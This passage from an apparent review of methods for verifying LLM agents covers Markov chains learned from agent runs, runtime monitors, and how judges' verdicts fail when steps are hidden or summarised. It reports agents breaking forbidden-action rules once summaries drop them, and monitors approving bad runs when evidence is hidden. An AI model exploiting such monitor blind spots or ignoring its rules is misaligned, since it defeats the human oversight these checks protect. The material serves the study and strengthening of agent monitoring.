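The review by Dantas and colleagues rates the evidence for the whole field. They searched six databases in May 2026, before AgentLTL and Lean4Agent appeared, and included 38 studies. They used GRADE, a scheme from medicine, to rate the certainty of nine principal claims as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. Each claim started at High and lost a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

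Seven of the nine claims received a final rating of Very Low, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They include the claims that monitors achieve full compliance in closed settings, that agents evade blocks, and that translations into the planning language PDDL have low accuracy. Most of the seven rest on a single study.

The other two claims, both rated Moderate, are that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on Agent-SafetyBench and that language models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90 per cent of the time. Neither is about whether a formal checker catches what it should. AgentLTL's results would probably not be rated much higher by the same criteria, because they come from one study that mostly used artificial tools.

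One person selected the studies for the review. When three people later repeated part of the screening, they found 11 relevant papers that the review had missed and three included papers that they considered out of scope. The starting level for the ratings is also generous. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues chose High because a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled study. They advise stricter readers to lower every rating by one level. Starting at Low would lower the ratings by two levels, which would put all nine claims at Very Low.

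## Experiments on models learned from many trajectories

The rule checks in the previous section apply to one run at a time. A shop that plans to let an agent handle thousands of refunds also needs to know how often the agent will go wrong. Researchers estimate this by combining many runs into one model, usually a finite automaton or a Markov chain, and analyzing the model, for example to find the probability of reaching a bad state. For Markov chains, Dantas and colleagues call this *probabilistic model checking*. The results are exact for the model, but they can be wrong about the agent even if every label in every trace is right, because the model is estimated from a sample of runs.

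### Automata from programs and neural networks

In 1972 Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman published a method, now known as k-tails, for learning an automaton from examples of behaviour. It merges two points in the observed sequences if the same continuations of up to k steps follow both. Thirty years later Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus introduced *specification mining*. They recorded how programs used a software library, learned an automaton of the usual order of calls, and treated departures from it as possible bugs. The method found real bugs, but it relies on common behaviour being mostly correct. If an agent skips the manager's approval in most of its runs, the mined specification will allow that.

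Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata from recurrent neural networks in 2018. These networks read a text one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. The method runs the network on strings it selects, builds an automaton from the results, and searches for strings that the two classify differently. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on its test data, but the search soon found strings that it misclassified, such as "25.net". Probing an agent this way takes far more computation, because each run takes many steps and the same task can turn out differently every time. Most researchers studying agents therefore learn models from a fixed collection of runs.

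### How ATLAS learns a Markov chain

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. The agent, which ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, made 20 attempts of at most 20 steps on each of 12 practice machines with deliberate flaws. An attempt succeeded if the agent gained full control of the machine.

The raw logs vary too much for counting, since the agent seldom gives the same command and gets the same output twice. The same language model therefore translates them in three passes:

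1. It reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the machine's responses, such as "discovery" or "error".
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and labels every step with one action category and one response category.

Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, then learns the chain. It arranges the labelled runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how many runs take each branch. It merges points in the tree if runs continue from them in similar ways and with similar frequencies, and turns the counts into probabilities. Two steps with the same label can stay separate if what tends to follow them differs, so a state can carry some information about what came before.

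The learned chains for two of the machines had 57 and 41 states. Twenty runs of at most 20 steps contain at most 400 steps, so each state was visited on average at most about seven times in the 57-state chain and ten times in the 41-state chain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report testing the chains on runs left out of the learning, or how often the language model's labels were right. They leave probabilistic model checking of the chains to future work.

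### What the learned chains revealed

On one machine, every path in the chain led to success, but the agent often took a detour. After finding the weakness it needed, the agent successfully used it at the next step in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. A developer reading a single log could see such a detour but not how common it is. The 30 per cent figure is a rough estimate. If each of the 20 runs reached this point once, it represents six runs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent. Faulty commands often followed one kind of look-up, which gives a developer something specific to investigate.

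Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced the larger chains to make them readable. They cut the chain with 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success, which showed that reading a particular file was the crucial step. They cut the other chain to seven states by keeping only the most likely moves from each state and merging loops, though this hid an important step inside a merged group. These methods are useful for learning how the agent succeeds but unsuitable for finding dangerous behaviour, because a rare move towards a harmful action would be among the first to be removed.

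The chains also helped weaker models on the same machines. A program tracked the weaker model's position in the chain and suggested one action at a time. With this help, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 23 of 60 runs instead of 1, and one with 8 billion in 17 instead of 3. With a fixed summary of the most common successful path, the larger model succeeded in 7 runs and the smaller in 1. The program also detected dead ends and repeated actions, which may explain part of its advantage over the summary. The experiment shows that the chains contain usable routes to success, but it doesn't test whether their probabilities are accurate.

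### A refund agent as a four-state chain

Suppose the shop records 200 refund cases and reduces them to four states: the agent is looking up the order, the agent is deciding on the refund, the case ended right, or the case ended wrong. The agent starts 160 cases with a look-up and goes straight to a decision in the other 40. The table shows how often each state came next after a look-up or a decision.

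| Current state | Look-up | Decision | Right ending | Wrong ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | 40 | 150 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Decision | 0 | 0 | 152 | 38 | 190 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives the probabilities. From a decision, the chance of a wrong ending is 38/190, or 0.2. From a look-up, the agent looks something up again with probability 0.2, decides with probability 0.75, and ends the case wrongly with probability 0.05, for instance by giving up. If f is the chance of a wrong ending from the look-up state, then

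f = 0.2f + 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.05,

so f = 0.25. Since 80 per cent of cases start with a look-up, the overall chance of a wrong ending is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, use the general form of this calculation. Let Q be the table of probabilities for moves between unfinished states, r the list of probabilities of moving from each of them directly to the ending in question, and I the identity matrix. The chance of eventually reaching that ending from each state is then

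(I − Q)⁻¹ r.

In the refund example, 48 of the 200 cases ended wrongly, which is 24 per cent, the same as the Markov chain's figure. The two always agree when every run has finished and the chain's probabilities are plain shares of the counts, so the shop doesn't need a chain to estimate its overall failure rate. A chain is more useful for predicting the effect of changes, such as making the agent take a different first step. Those predictions depend on how the states were chosen.

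### Splitting a state by its history

The decision state merges decisions that followed a look-up with decisions that didn't, and separating them changes the predicted effect of requiring a look-up in every case. With the merged state, the chain predicts that if the shop introduced this requirement, every case would have a 25 per cent chance of ending wrongly, which is slightly worse than without it.

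| Decision | Right ending | Wrong ending | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a look-up | 138 | 12 | 8% |
| Without a look-up | 14 | 26 | 65% |

The chance of a wrong ending from the look-up state is now (0.75 × 0.08 + 0.05) / 0.8, or 13.75 per cent. The overall rate without the requirement is still 24 per cent, so under the new chain the requirement would prevent more than two fifths of the failures. This assumes that the 40 cases without a look-up would have ended wrongly at the same rate as the rest if the agent had done one. If the agent skipped the look-up because those customers gave no order number, the benefit would be smaller.

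The merged state would also make a monitor underestimate the risk. When the agent is about to decide without having looked up the order, the merged chain gives a risk of 20 per cent instead of 65.

Tran-Truong and Le propose two tests to detect such problems. The timing test compares how long successful runs take in the model and in the data. The dependence test compares the chain with one in which each move depends on the last two states. They generated 15 sets of artificial traces in which moves did depend on the last two states. The timing test accepted the simple chain for all 15 sets, and the dependence test rejected it for all 15. A model can therefore predict correctly when runs succeed and still be wrong about what leads to success. The dependence test covers only the last two states, so it could miss an instruction in the customer's first message that matters twenty steps later.

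Tran-Truong and Le did test their chains on held-out traces. In each of seven collections, they fitted a chain to 200 traces and compared it with 200 others. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by a given step never differed by more than 5.3 percentage points. However, they had generated all these traces from Markov chains, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain when one exists. They say it does not show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

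Alergia can make the split in the refund example by itself if it has enough data. In its original form, it keeps two states apart if the share of some next step differs between them by more than

√(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and α controls how readily it separates states. With α = 0.05, 150 decisions after a look-up and 40 without one, the limit is 0.33. The actual difference is 0.57, so the states stay separate. With a tenth of the data, which is 20 runs as in ATLAS, there would be 15 and 4 decisions, and the limit would be 1.03. Two shares can never differ by more than 1, so the algorithm would merge these states whatever happened after them.

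Splitting states also leaves less data for each estimate. In the refund example, the 95 per cent interval is about 15 to 26 per cent for the merged decision state and about 50 to 78 per cent for decisions without a look-up. Ten more yes-or-no distinctions could split a state into up to 1,024 parts, most of which would have no data in a sample of this size.

Runs can also differ in ways that the states don't record, such as task difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 44 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of 72 per cent. A single chain predicts that five attempts at the same task will all succeed 19 per cent of the time (0.72⁵), but the true figure is 51 per cent. Tran-Truong and Le suggest using such gaps to detect hidden differences between runs.

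### Updating the model while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov decision process while an agent works. This model separates the agent's choice of a tool from the uncertain result of using it. Developers define the states by hand, and the monitor keeps updating the probabilities. A model checker called Storm then recomputes quantities such as the chance of success and the expected number of steps. For an agent that repairs software, a very high expected number of steps could mean that it is stuck in a loop and someone should stop it. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no figures on how accurate its predictions are.

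A follow-up, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), learns the states from logs. It builds a tree of yes-or-no conditions on recorded variables, such as "the tests passed" or "more than 0 files written", and each leaf of the tree becomes a state. A program can evaluate these conditions exactly, whereas ATLAS depends on a language model's reading of each step. At each branch, the algorithm picks the condition that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. This may not be the condition that best predicts failure, so the tree could group two situations in which the agent uses the same tool into one state, even if one is much more dangerous.

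The model does not specify how the agent chooses its tools, so the checker computes the best or worst result over all possible choices. The prototype reports the highest possible chance of success and the lowest possible chance of failure. Both figures assume that the agent always makes the best choice, so they can understate risk, although Koohestani and colleagues suggest using such bounds as conservative indicators of it. Suppose one tool fails 1 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and the agent picks the worse one nine times out of ten. The agent will fail about 54 per cent of the time, but the prototype would report a 1 per cent chance of failure. A cautious monitor would report the highest possible chance of failure instead.

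They also use the model to flag unusual runs, by multiplying the probabilities of a run's moves and comparing the result with past runs. They tested this on 1,000 ordinary traces of random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies. The method detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. They attribute these to states that merge too much. They have not yet built the part of the system that would split such states in response to counterexamples.

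*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) reports more extensive experiments with a monitor that predicts violations. Experts choose the conditions that define the states of a Markov chain, and the system learns the chain from runs recorded before deployment. In a household example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", or about 17 per cent. If the predicted chance of staying safe drops below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's instructions or stops the agent. Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent completed 80 per cent as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

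They also tested the monitor on a self-driving system in a simulator, without a language model. At the threshold that raised no false alarms, the average warning time before a violation was as long as 15.8 seconds in one scenario. But it was under a second in three of the seven scenarios, and in one of these it was a hundredth of a second, too short to do anything.

### Failures that never occurred in the sample

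If none of n independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent, and 200 with 1.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. These limits apply only if future cases resemble the sample, so 3,000 ordinary refund requests provide little evidence about how the agent treats a customer who is trying to trick it.

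Koohestani and colleagues treat moves that never occurred as impossible, so their model assigns zero probability to any failure missing from the logs. They acknowledge that the model may not cover unobserved behaviour. Merging states helps a little, because a merged model can predict sequences that never occurred. But the planned refinement would treat a predicted violation as spurious if the logs don't support it, whereas the method of Clarke and colleagues checks the violation against the original system. An agent may be able to produce a sequence that its logs don't contain, so splitting states to remove that sequence could remove a correct warning.

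Wang and Wei avoid zero probabilities by adding one imaginary observation of every move that experts consider possible. If a state has three possible moves, one of which is failure, and failure never occurred in 200 visits, the estimated chance of failure is 1/203, or 0.5 per cent. After only 20 visits it would be 1/23, or 4.3 per cent. The only failure counted in either estimate is imaginary, so neither measures the risk.

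Estimates for moves that did occur can also be very uncertain. In Tran-Truong and Le's chains, the 95 per cent interval for the probability of a move between unfinished states was typically about 11 percentage points wide, and up to 34 for some. For one type of agent, the estimated chance of finishing successfully right after a retry was 3.4 per cent, with an interval from 0.4 to 9.2 per cent.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities of single moves can become large errors in the final answer. Suppose that in each tenth of a second a car has a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a manoeuvre and a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing, and otherwise stays in the same state. It will eventually crash with probability one half. If the estimate of the crash risk in each tenth of a second is 0.2 per cent, the calculated probability becomes two thirds. Wang and Wei use a formula for the number of observations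 needed to keep the final error within a chosen limit. This number grows with the square of a factor that measures how much the chain magnifies errors. In the driving experiments the factor was at least ten million, which multiplies the required data by about 10¹⁴. They therefore used a narrower guarantee that needs less data. They learned each driving chain from 30 runs, which they say is still well below what certification requires.

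### Agents that change

A learned chain describes the agent that produced the runs. If the shop switches to a newer language model or rewrites the agent's instructions, the old probabilities may no longer apply. Adding new runs to the old counts corrects the probabilities only slowly. Suppose the old agent failed in 10 of 1,000 cases and the new one has failed in 10 of its first 50. The combined failure rate is 1.9 per cent, but the new agent's rate so far is 20 per cent. Tran-Truong and Le recommend dividing the data into separate periods when their tests indicate that behaviour has changed.

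An agent that keeps learning can also move into situations where its model has little data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, notes that current estimates of how well an abstraction fits often assume fixed data, but the data change as the agent's behaviour changes. In his example, a delivery robot trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe because the robot has seldom been there and has not encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that a verifier mark such routes as uncertified until there is more data.

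A monitor can change the agent's behaviour, because the agent may act differently once a warning enters its instructions. Wang and Wei learned their chains from agents without a monitor and did not update them during operation, so the chains still predict what the agent would have done without the warning. If the agent turns off the stove, the next state records this and the prediction adjusts. But if the agent only becomes more careful, the recorded conditions may all stay the same, in which case the monitor will keep reporting the old risk.

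## Experiments that hide part of a trajectory from the checker

A checker often sees less than the whole log. It may get only a summary of a long run, or the agent may have delegated part of the work to another agent that returned only a result. Theory shows which verdicts can survive such omissions, but not how often they do. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how often verdicts survive when language models judge agents' runs. They call the survival of a correct verdict *verification transport*.

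### One run in three views

The experiment uses finished runs and never reruns the agent or its tools. Each judge sees the full record of a run, then the record with a block of steps hidden, and then the record with the block restored. The task, outcome, correct label and judge's instructions stay the same, so a change in the agent's behavior can't explain a changed verdict.

There are three ways of hiding steps:

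- *Macro abstraction* shows several tool calls and their results as one operation.
- *Delegation* puts a block of steps behind a boundary, as if another agent had carried them out.
- *History compaction* replaces the older part of the run with a marker and keeps recent steps, including the last tool call and its result.

In the published procedure, all three replace the block with a marker and an identifier, without writing a summary or using a second agent. Macro abstraction and delegation may often hide nearly the same steps, which would explain why their results are almost identical.

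The runs come from four collections. The judge rates one particular step in each of 250 runs from AgentProcessBench. It decides whether the agent behaved safely in each of 758 runs from ATBench, and picks the better run in each of 441 pairs from PlanRewardBench. For each of 754 runs from AgentDojo, it decides whether the agent did what the user asked without obeying instructions planted in a file or web page.

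Seven models served as judges, from the small GPT-OSS 20B to Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and each followed four protocols:

- **Direct:** the judge gives a verdict at once.
- **Evidence:** the judge first decides whether the visible evidence is sufficient, and abstains if it is not.
- **Request:** the judge may ask for one hidden block before it decides.
- **Audit:** the judge reviews its verdict from the evidence protocol, without any new evidence, and may change it or abstain.

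### Counting failures

Suppose a judge is right about 150 of 200 refund cases when given the full log. With steps hidden, it is still right about 105 of those 150, but it is wrong about 20 and gives no verdict on 25. Those 45 failures make the failure rate 30 per cent (45/150). Suppose restoring the log then corrects 38 of the 45 failures (84 per cent) but makes 5 of the 105 correct verdicts wrong (about 5 per cent).

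The failure rate differs from the loss of accuracy because it excludes the 50 cases that the judge got wrong at the start, even if hiding steps corrects some of them. If hiding steps corrected 15 of them, the judge would be right about 120 cases in all, and its accuracy would fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

Across all models, protocols and collections, Sheshanarayana and Goli found failure rates of 31.0 per cent for macro abstraction, 30.9 per cent for delegation and 20.3 per cent for compaction. Restoring the record fixed 85.5 per cent of these failures but caused 5.2 per cent of the other verdicts to fail.

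These rates depend on how good the judges were. A judge that called every run safe would have a failure rate of zero, and one that guessed at random would have a rate of 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions. On ATBench, the judges' balanced accuracy with the full record was mostly between 51 and 66 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Many of their correct verdicts there must have been luck, so the failures are weak evidence of how a competent judge would do. The AgentDojo results are more informative, since most judges scored above 70 per cent there with direct verdicts.

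### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

A judge can fail by giving the wrong verdict or by giving none. The table shows both kinds of failure as percentages of the verdicts that were right on the full record. The last column gives the share of bad runs that a judge rejected on the full record and approved once steps were hidden. It combines the results for ATBench and AgentDojo across all three abstractions.

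| Protocol | Macro: wrong | Macro: none | Compaction: wrong | Compaction: none | Bad runs newly approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 0.9 | 41.3 |
| Evidence | 10.6 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 29.4 |
| Request | 17.5 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 5.0 | 26.2 |
| Audit | 9.4 | 39.9 | 11.6 | 19.1 | 24.8 |

The direct protocol has the lowest failure rate and the most false approvals. False rejections of good runs were much less common than false approvals, occurring in 4.7 to 13.1 per cent of cases. This makes sense, because the hidden block may contain the only evidence of a fault, such as the step where the refund agent opened another customer's file.

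Under macro abstraction, asking about evidence reduced wrong verdicts by 5.2 percentage points compared with the direct protocol, but increased missing verdicts by 23.3 points. The comparison is rough because each protocol starts from a different set of correct verdicts. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of wrong and missing verdicts. If a shop employee reads the log when the checker abstains, that takes a few minutes, but a false approval may let an improper payment through.

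Abstaining counts as a failure here, although it is the right response when the deciding step is hidden. Under macro abstraction, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 95.1 per cent of its correct AgentDojo verdicts with the audit protocol, but only 6.4 per cent with direct verdicts. Over all four collections, 91.4 per cent of its failures in the audit protocol were missing verdicts, so it had mostly abstained.

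The audit did more harm than good. With steps hidden, it fixed 8.7 per cent of the wrong or missing verdicts but spoiled 28.5 per cent of the correct ones. Judges could ask to see a hidden block, and did so in 43.3 per cent of the macro cases, but they still gave more wrong verdicts than with the direct protocol. Some may not have realised that the hidden steps mattered.

### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence

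A language model can answer the same question differently when asked again, so some verdicts would have changed even with nothing hidden. In two further tests with two of the models, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied how much of the selected block they hid and gave different amounts of help to judges that had failed. The first two columns of figures are failure rates, and the last three are the percentages of failures that recovered.

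| Collection and judge | A quarter hidden | Three quarters hidden | Asked again | Names restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 31.4 | 22.5 | 42.8 | 80.0 |
| AgentProcessBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 21.5 | 29.6 | 24.6 | 34.0 | 82.5 |
| ATBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 21.1 | 33.1 | 53.9 | 81.9 |
| ATBench, GPT-OSS 120B | 16.9 | 22.9 | 30.2 | 47.2 | 73.6 |

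Asking the judges again with the same evidence corrected between a fifth and a third of the failures. Hiding three times as much evidence raised the failure rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. Both results suggest that inconsistency in the judges' answers contributed to the failures.

The obvious control would be to ask again with the full record, but the paper reports no such test. Its other figures allow a rough substitute, because the restored view contains the same evidence as the full one. Under macro abstraction, 12.1 per cent of the failures did not recover and 5.3 per cent of the surviving verdicts were spoiled, so the share of initially correct verdicts that the judges lost even with all the evidence back was

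0.310 × 0.121 + 0.690 × 0.053 ≈ 0.074.

The same calculation gives about 8 per cent for both delegation and compaction. If the judges were equally unstable when steps were hidden, missing evidence would still have a large effect, accounting for roughly 24, 23 and 12 points of the three failure rates.

In the "names restored" condition, the judge saw which actions and tools the agent had used, in order, but no arguments, results or text. This resembles a trace whose only atomic facts are the names of the tools. Restoring the names recovered 9 to 21 points more than asking the judge again, and restoring the complete record recovered another 26 to 49. From names alone, a judge can tell whether an approval came before a payment, but not whether the agent paid the right amount.

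### Faults that never reach the reply

Another experiment uses a simulated refund desk. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied correct runs from a scripted agent and planted one fault in each copy, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small and fairly old model.

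When the judge read only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the clean versions just as often, because the text it read was the same. When it saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs. A verdict that stays correct when steps are hidden may therefore be correct by luck. For example, a judge that rejects most refunds will still reject the bad ones when it can't see the evidence against them.

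When Mohammadi asked the judge to check the steps, its flag rate was 100 points higher on the faulty runs than on their clean versions. The gap was only 69 points when the judge saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was acceptable, and it then missed most cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool. The results also depended on the software that ran the model. After an update, the reply-only judge gave the same decision on only 289 of the 400 runs.

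Missing inputs also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the step that made each failure inevitable. A model named the right step 30 per cent of the time when it had the full trace, and 17 per cent of the time when it had only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the description of the system. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent or component fell from 66 to 54 per cent.

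### When the checker is a program

The transport study uses language models as judges, and its abstractions remove evidence instead of translating it into logic. The study therefore measures how much hiding steps harms checking. A well-chosen symbolic summary may do much less harm, since it can keep every fact that a rule needs. A solver would return the same verdict each time it received the same formulas, but it couldn't recover a hidden fact either.

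Mohammadi also ran a conventional program with eight rules on the full logs of the refund desk. It caught every fault of four types, missed every fault of the other two, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. The two types it missed were an invented promise in the reply, which no rule covered, and a repeated order look-up where the agent should have read the policy. An extra rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 repeated look-ups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the eight original rules had passed. The order rules in AgentLTL could be too strict in the same way.

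*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checkers on computer tasks such as editing documents. One was a program that reads the final state of the software, and the other was a model judge that reads the agent's log and selected screenshots. The program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 runs, and the judge agreed on 95. The program also had better evidence, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from replacing the model with fixed rules.

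### What real summaries drop and add

A marker at least shows that something is missing, but a reader may not notice what a language model's summary leaves out. Agents rely on such summaries to continue once a log becomes too long. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as not to send email outside the company, and later asked for something the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in view, but after one round of summarising they did so in 30 per cent of cases. In 81 of these cases, three model judges decided by majority whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where the judges found it, and in 40 per cent of the other 63.

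One test uses the same three views as the transport study. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full history, broke it 60 per cent of the time when it had a summary that left the rule out, and never broke it after Chen put the rule back into the summary. These results are about agents, but a checker that took its specification from the summary without the rule could not enforce that rule.

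Summaries can also contain things that never happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 26,881 entries in summaries of an agent's work with simulated apps. They used a model to test whether each entry had a source in a tool's output or the previous summary. Only 3.4 per cent of exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 67.7 per cent of open tasks and 86.1 per cent of user requests listed as pending. They treat these shares as upper bounds because their test tends to miss sources. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by carrying out an entry in the summary. In one of these runs, the user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for, but the summary listed "send the movie list" as the next step, and the agent sent every title.

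A checker that mistook such an entry for the user's request would approve the action. The risk is lowest for facts easiest to put into formulas, such as order numbers and dates, and highest for statements of what the user wants.

### Keeping the link to the log

In the transport study, each marker's identifier points to the stored original events, so restoring a block returns those events rather than a reconstruction. Min and Chen use the log earlier, when the agent's software writes the summary. Their system looks for evidence for each entry, deletes entries that appear to have none, and leaves the rest unchanged. In four settings, this raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. Because the system only deletes entries, it can't restore a rule that the summary omitted.

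Replacing a full log with a summary saves storage, but an agent that relies on the summary may solve fewer tasks. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an agent solved 85.7 per cent of its tasks with its full history and 77.1 per cent with the best compression method. The drop was larger on harder tasks.

A stored log helps only if a model or program reads it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models on three collections of long tasks and found that saving the full history to a file the agent could open was not consistently better than the agent's own summary. The judges who could request hidden steps did so in only 37.4 per cent of all cases. In a lifting system, a program rather than a model can decide when to read the log. If a formula depends on whether a manager approved the refund and the summary has no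 value for that fact, the program can follow the identifier and read the missing steps.

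## Evidence from a deployed service that checks answers against policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which works much like the check in the kettle example. A business uploads a policy document, and the service translates it into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. AWS previewed the service in December 2024 and released it fully in August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works and how often it errs in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of them list AWS as an affiliation.

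### From a policy document to rules

The service splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express in logic and writes variables and rules for an SMT solver. Each variable has a type, such as a number or a yes-or-no fact, and an English description, such as "days since purchase". If a rule has a syntax error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

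Different passages may use different names for the same thing, so the service then compares the variables. It merges those that are close in meaning and renames those that share a name but differ in meaning. An and colleagues do not report how often this step goes wrong. "Days since purchase" and "days since delivery" would be hard to tell apart because their descriptions are so similar.

People can then review the rules, though the service does not require it. A program flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in the solver's notation or as English sentences built from fixed templates, so no language model can distort them. They can also write test questions or judge scenarios that the solver generates from the rules. A generated scenario is already in logic, so a wrong outcome must come from the rules, not from translating a question.

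Long documents take a lot of work to vet. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. At two minutes per rule, reading all the rules once would take about 49 hours, and the reviewer would still have to think about how they interact. For documents in legal or narrative prose, AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests having a language model rewrite the text as plain rules before uploading it. This adds another translation that somebody has to compare with the original.

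### Three translations and seven findings

The service makes a new translation for every answer. It uses three language models to separate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C, expressed in the policy's variables. In the kettle example, P is d = 40 and C is R.

The solver compares the three translations by meaning. The confidence in a pair of P and C is the share of translations that entail "if P, then C" without ruling out P. If two models use the purchase date and the third uses the delivery date, the pair with d = 40 has a confidence of 2/3 and the pair with d = 25 has 1/3. By default, the service requires all three models to agree, so it gives no verdict here. It shows the user two differing translations and a case that fits only one of them.

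If the models agree, the solver tests the claim against the rules. The service returns the first of these findings that applies:

| Finding | Condition | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply that runs to many pages |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations do not agree | One model counts from delivery |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the text | "This kettle is very quiet" |
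| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | A customer at day 25, if rule 2 wrongly starts at day 20 |
| Invalid | The rules and premises entail that the conclusion is false | "You can have a refund" at day 40 |
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion | "You can't have a refund" at day 40 |
| Satisfiable | The rules and premises leave the conclusion open | A refund when nobody knows the purchase date |

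The service looks for a contradiction before it considers "valid", so it cannot approve an answer merely because two rules conflict.

Translating three times protects against mistakes in reading the answer, but not against mistakes in the rules. If the policy's only date variable counts days since delivery, all three models will correctly enter 25, and the service will approve the refund with full confidence. The three translations also take time, and checking one answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

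A "valid" finding covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may return "valid" for this claim if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service only returns findings and never blocks an answer itself, so the customer's software determines what happens to the answer.

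### Thirty-five cents short

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season price is 75 per cent of that. Seniors get a 40 per cent discount, but any discount incurs a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $0.60 in packs of five. If they use credits, the discount is at most 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to whatever they spend.

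A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that her money is not enough. Without credits, this is correct:

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = 35.75.

She is 35 cents short. With credits, her discount shrinks and the fee rises to 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125. But she can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, which costs her

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = 35.3375.

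She can get in with six cents to spare. The service found the chatbot's answer "satisfiable" and returned two scenarios. In one, she uses credits and enters, and in the other, she doesn't use them and can't enter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, judged the answer valid. Both dismissed credits because they reduce the discount.

The finding understates the mistake. She asked whether she *can* visit, and "no" is wrong because there is a way to do it. The service treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, like a missing purchase date, although she can choose it. Its logic has no "there is" or "for all", so it cannot directly express that some number of credits would be enough. The service still does not approve the answer, which is what matters most to the park.

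The two scenarios also treat the final admission fee inconsistently. The variable is 38.125 in one, which is an amount before tax, and 35.75 in the other, which includes tax. The verdict is the same either way, and the discrepancy may only be a slip in preparing the example, but a person vetting the rules has to notice this kind of detail.

### What the benchmark found

The team measured accuracy with ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. Their version has 377 valid answers and 186 that are not valid. Fourteen of the 186 belong to questions that the documents do not answer. The team made the other 172 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or changing "yes" to "no". The altered version is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

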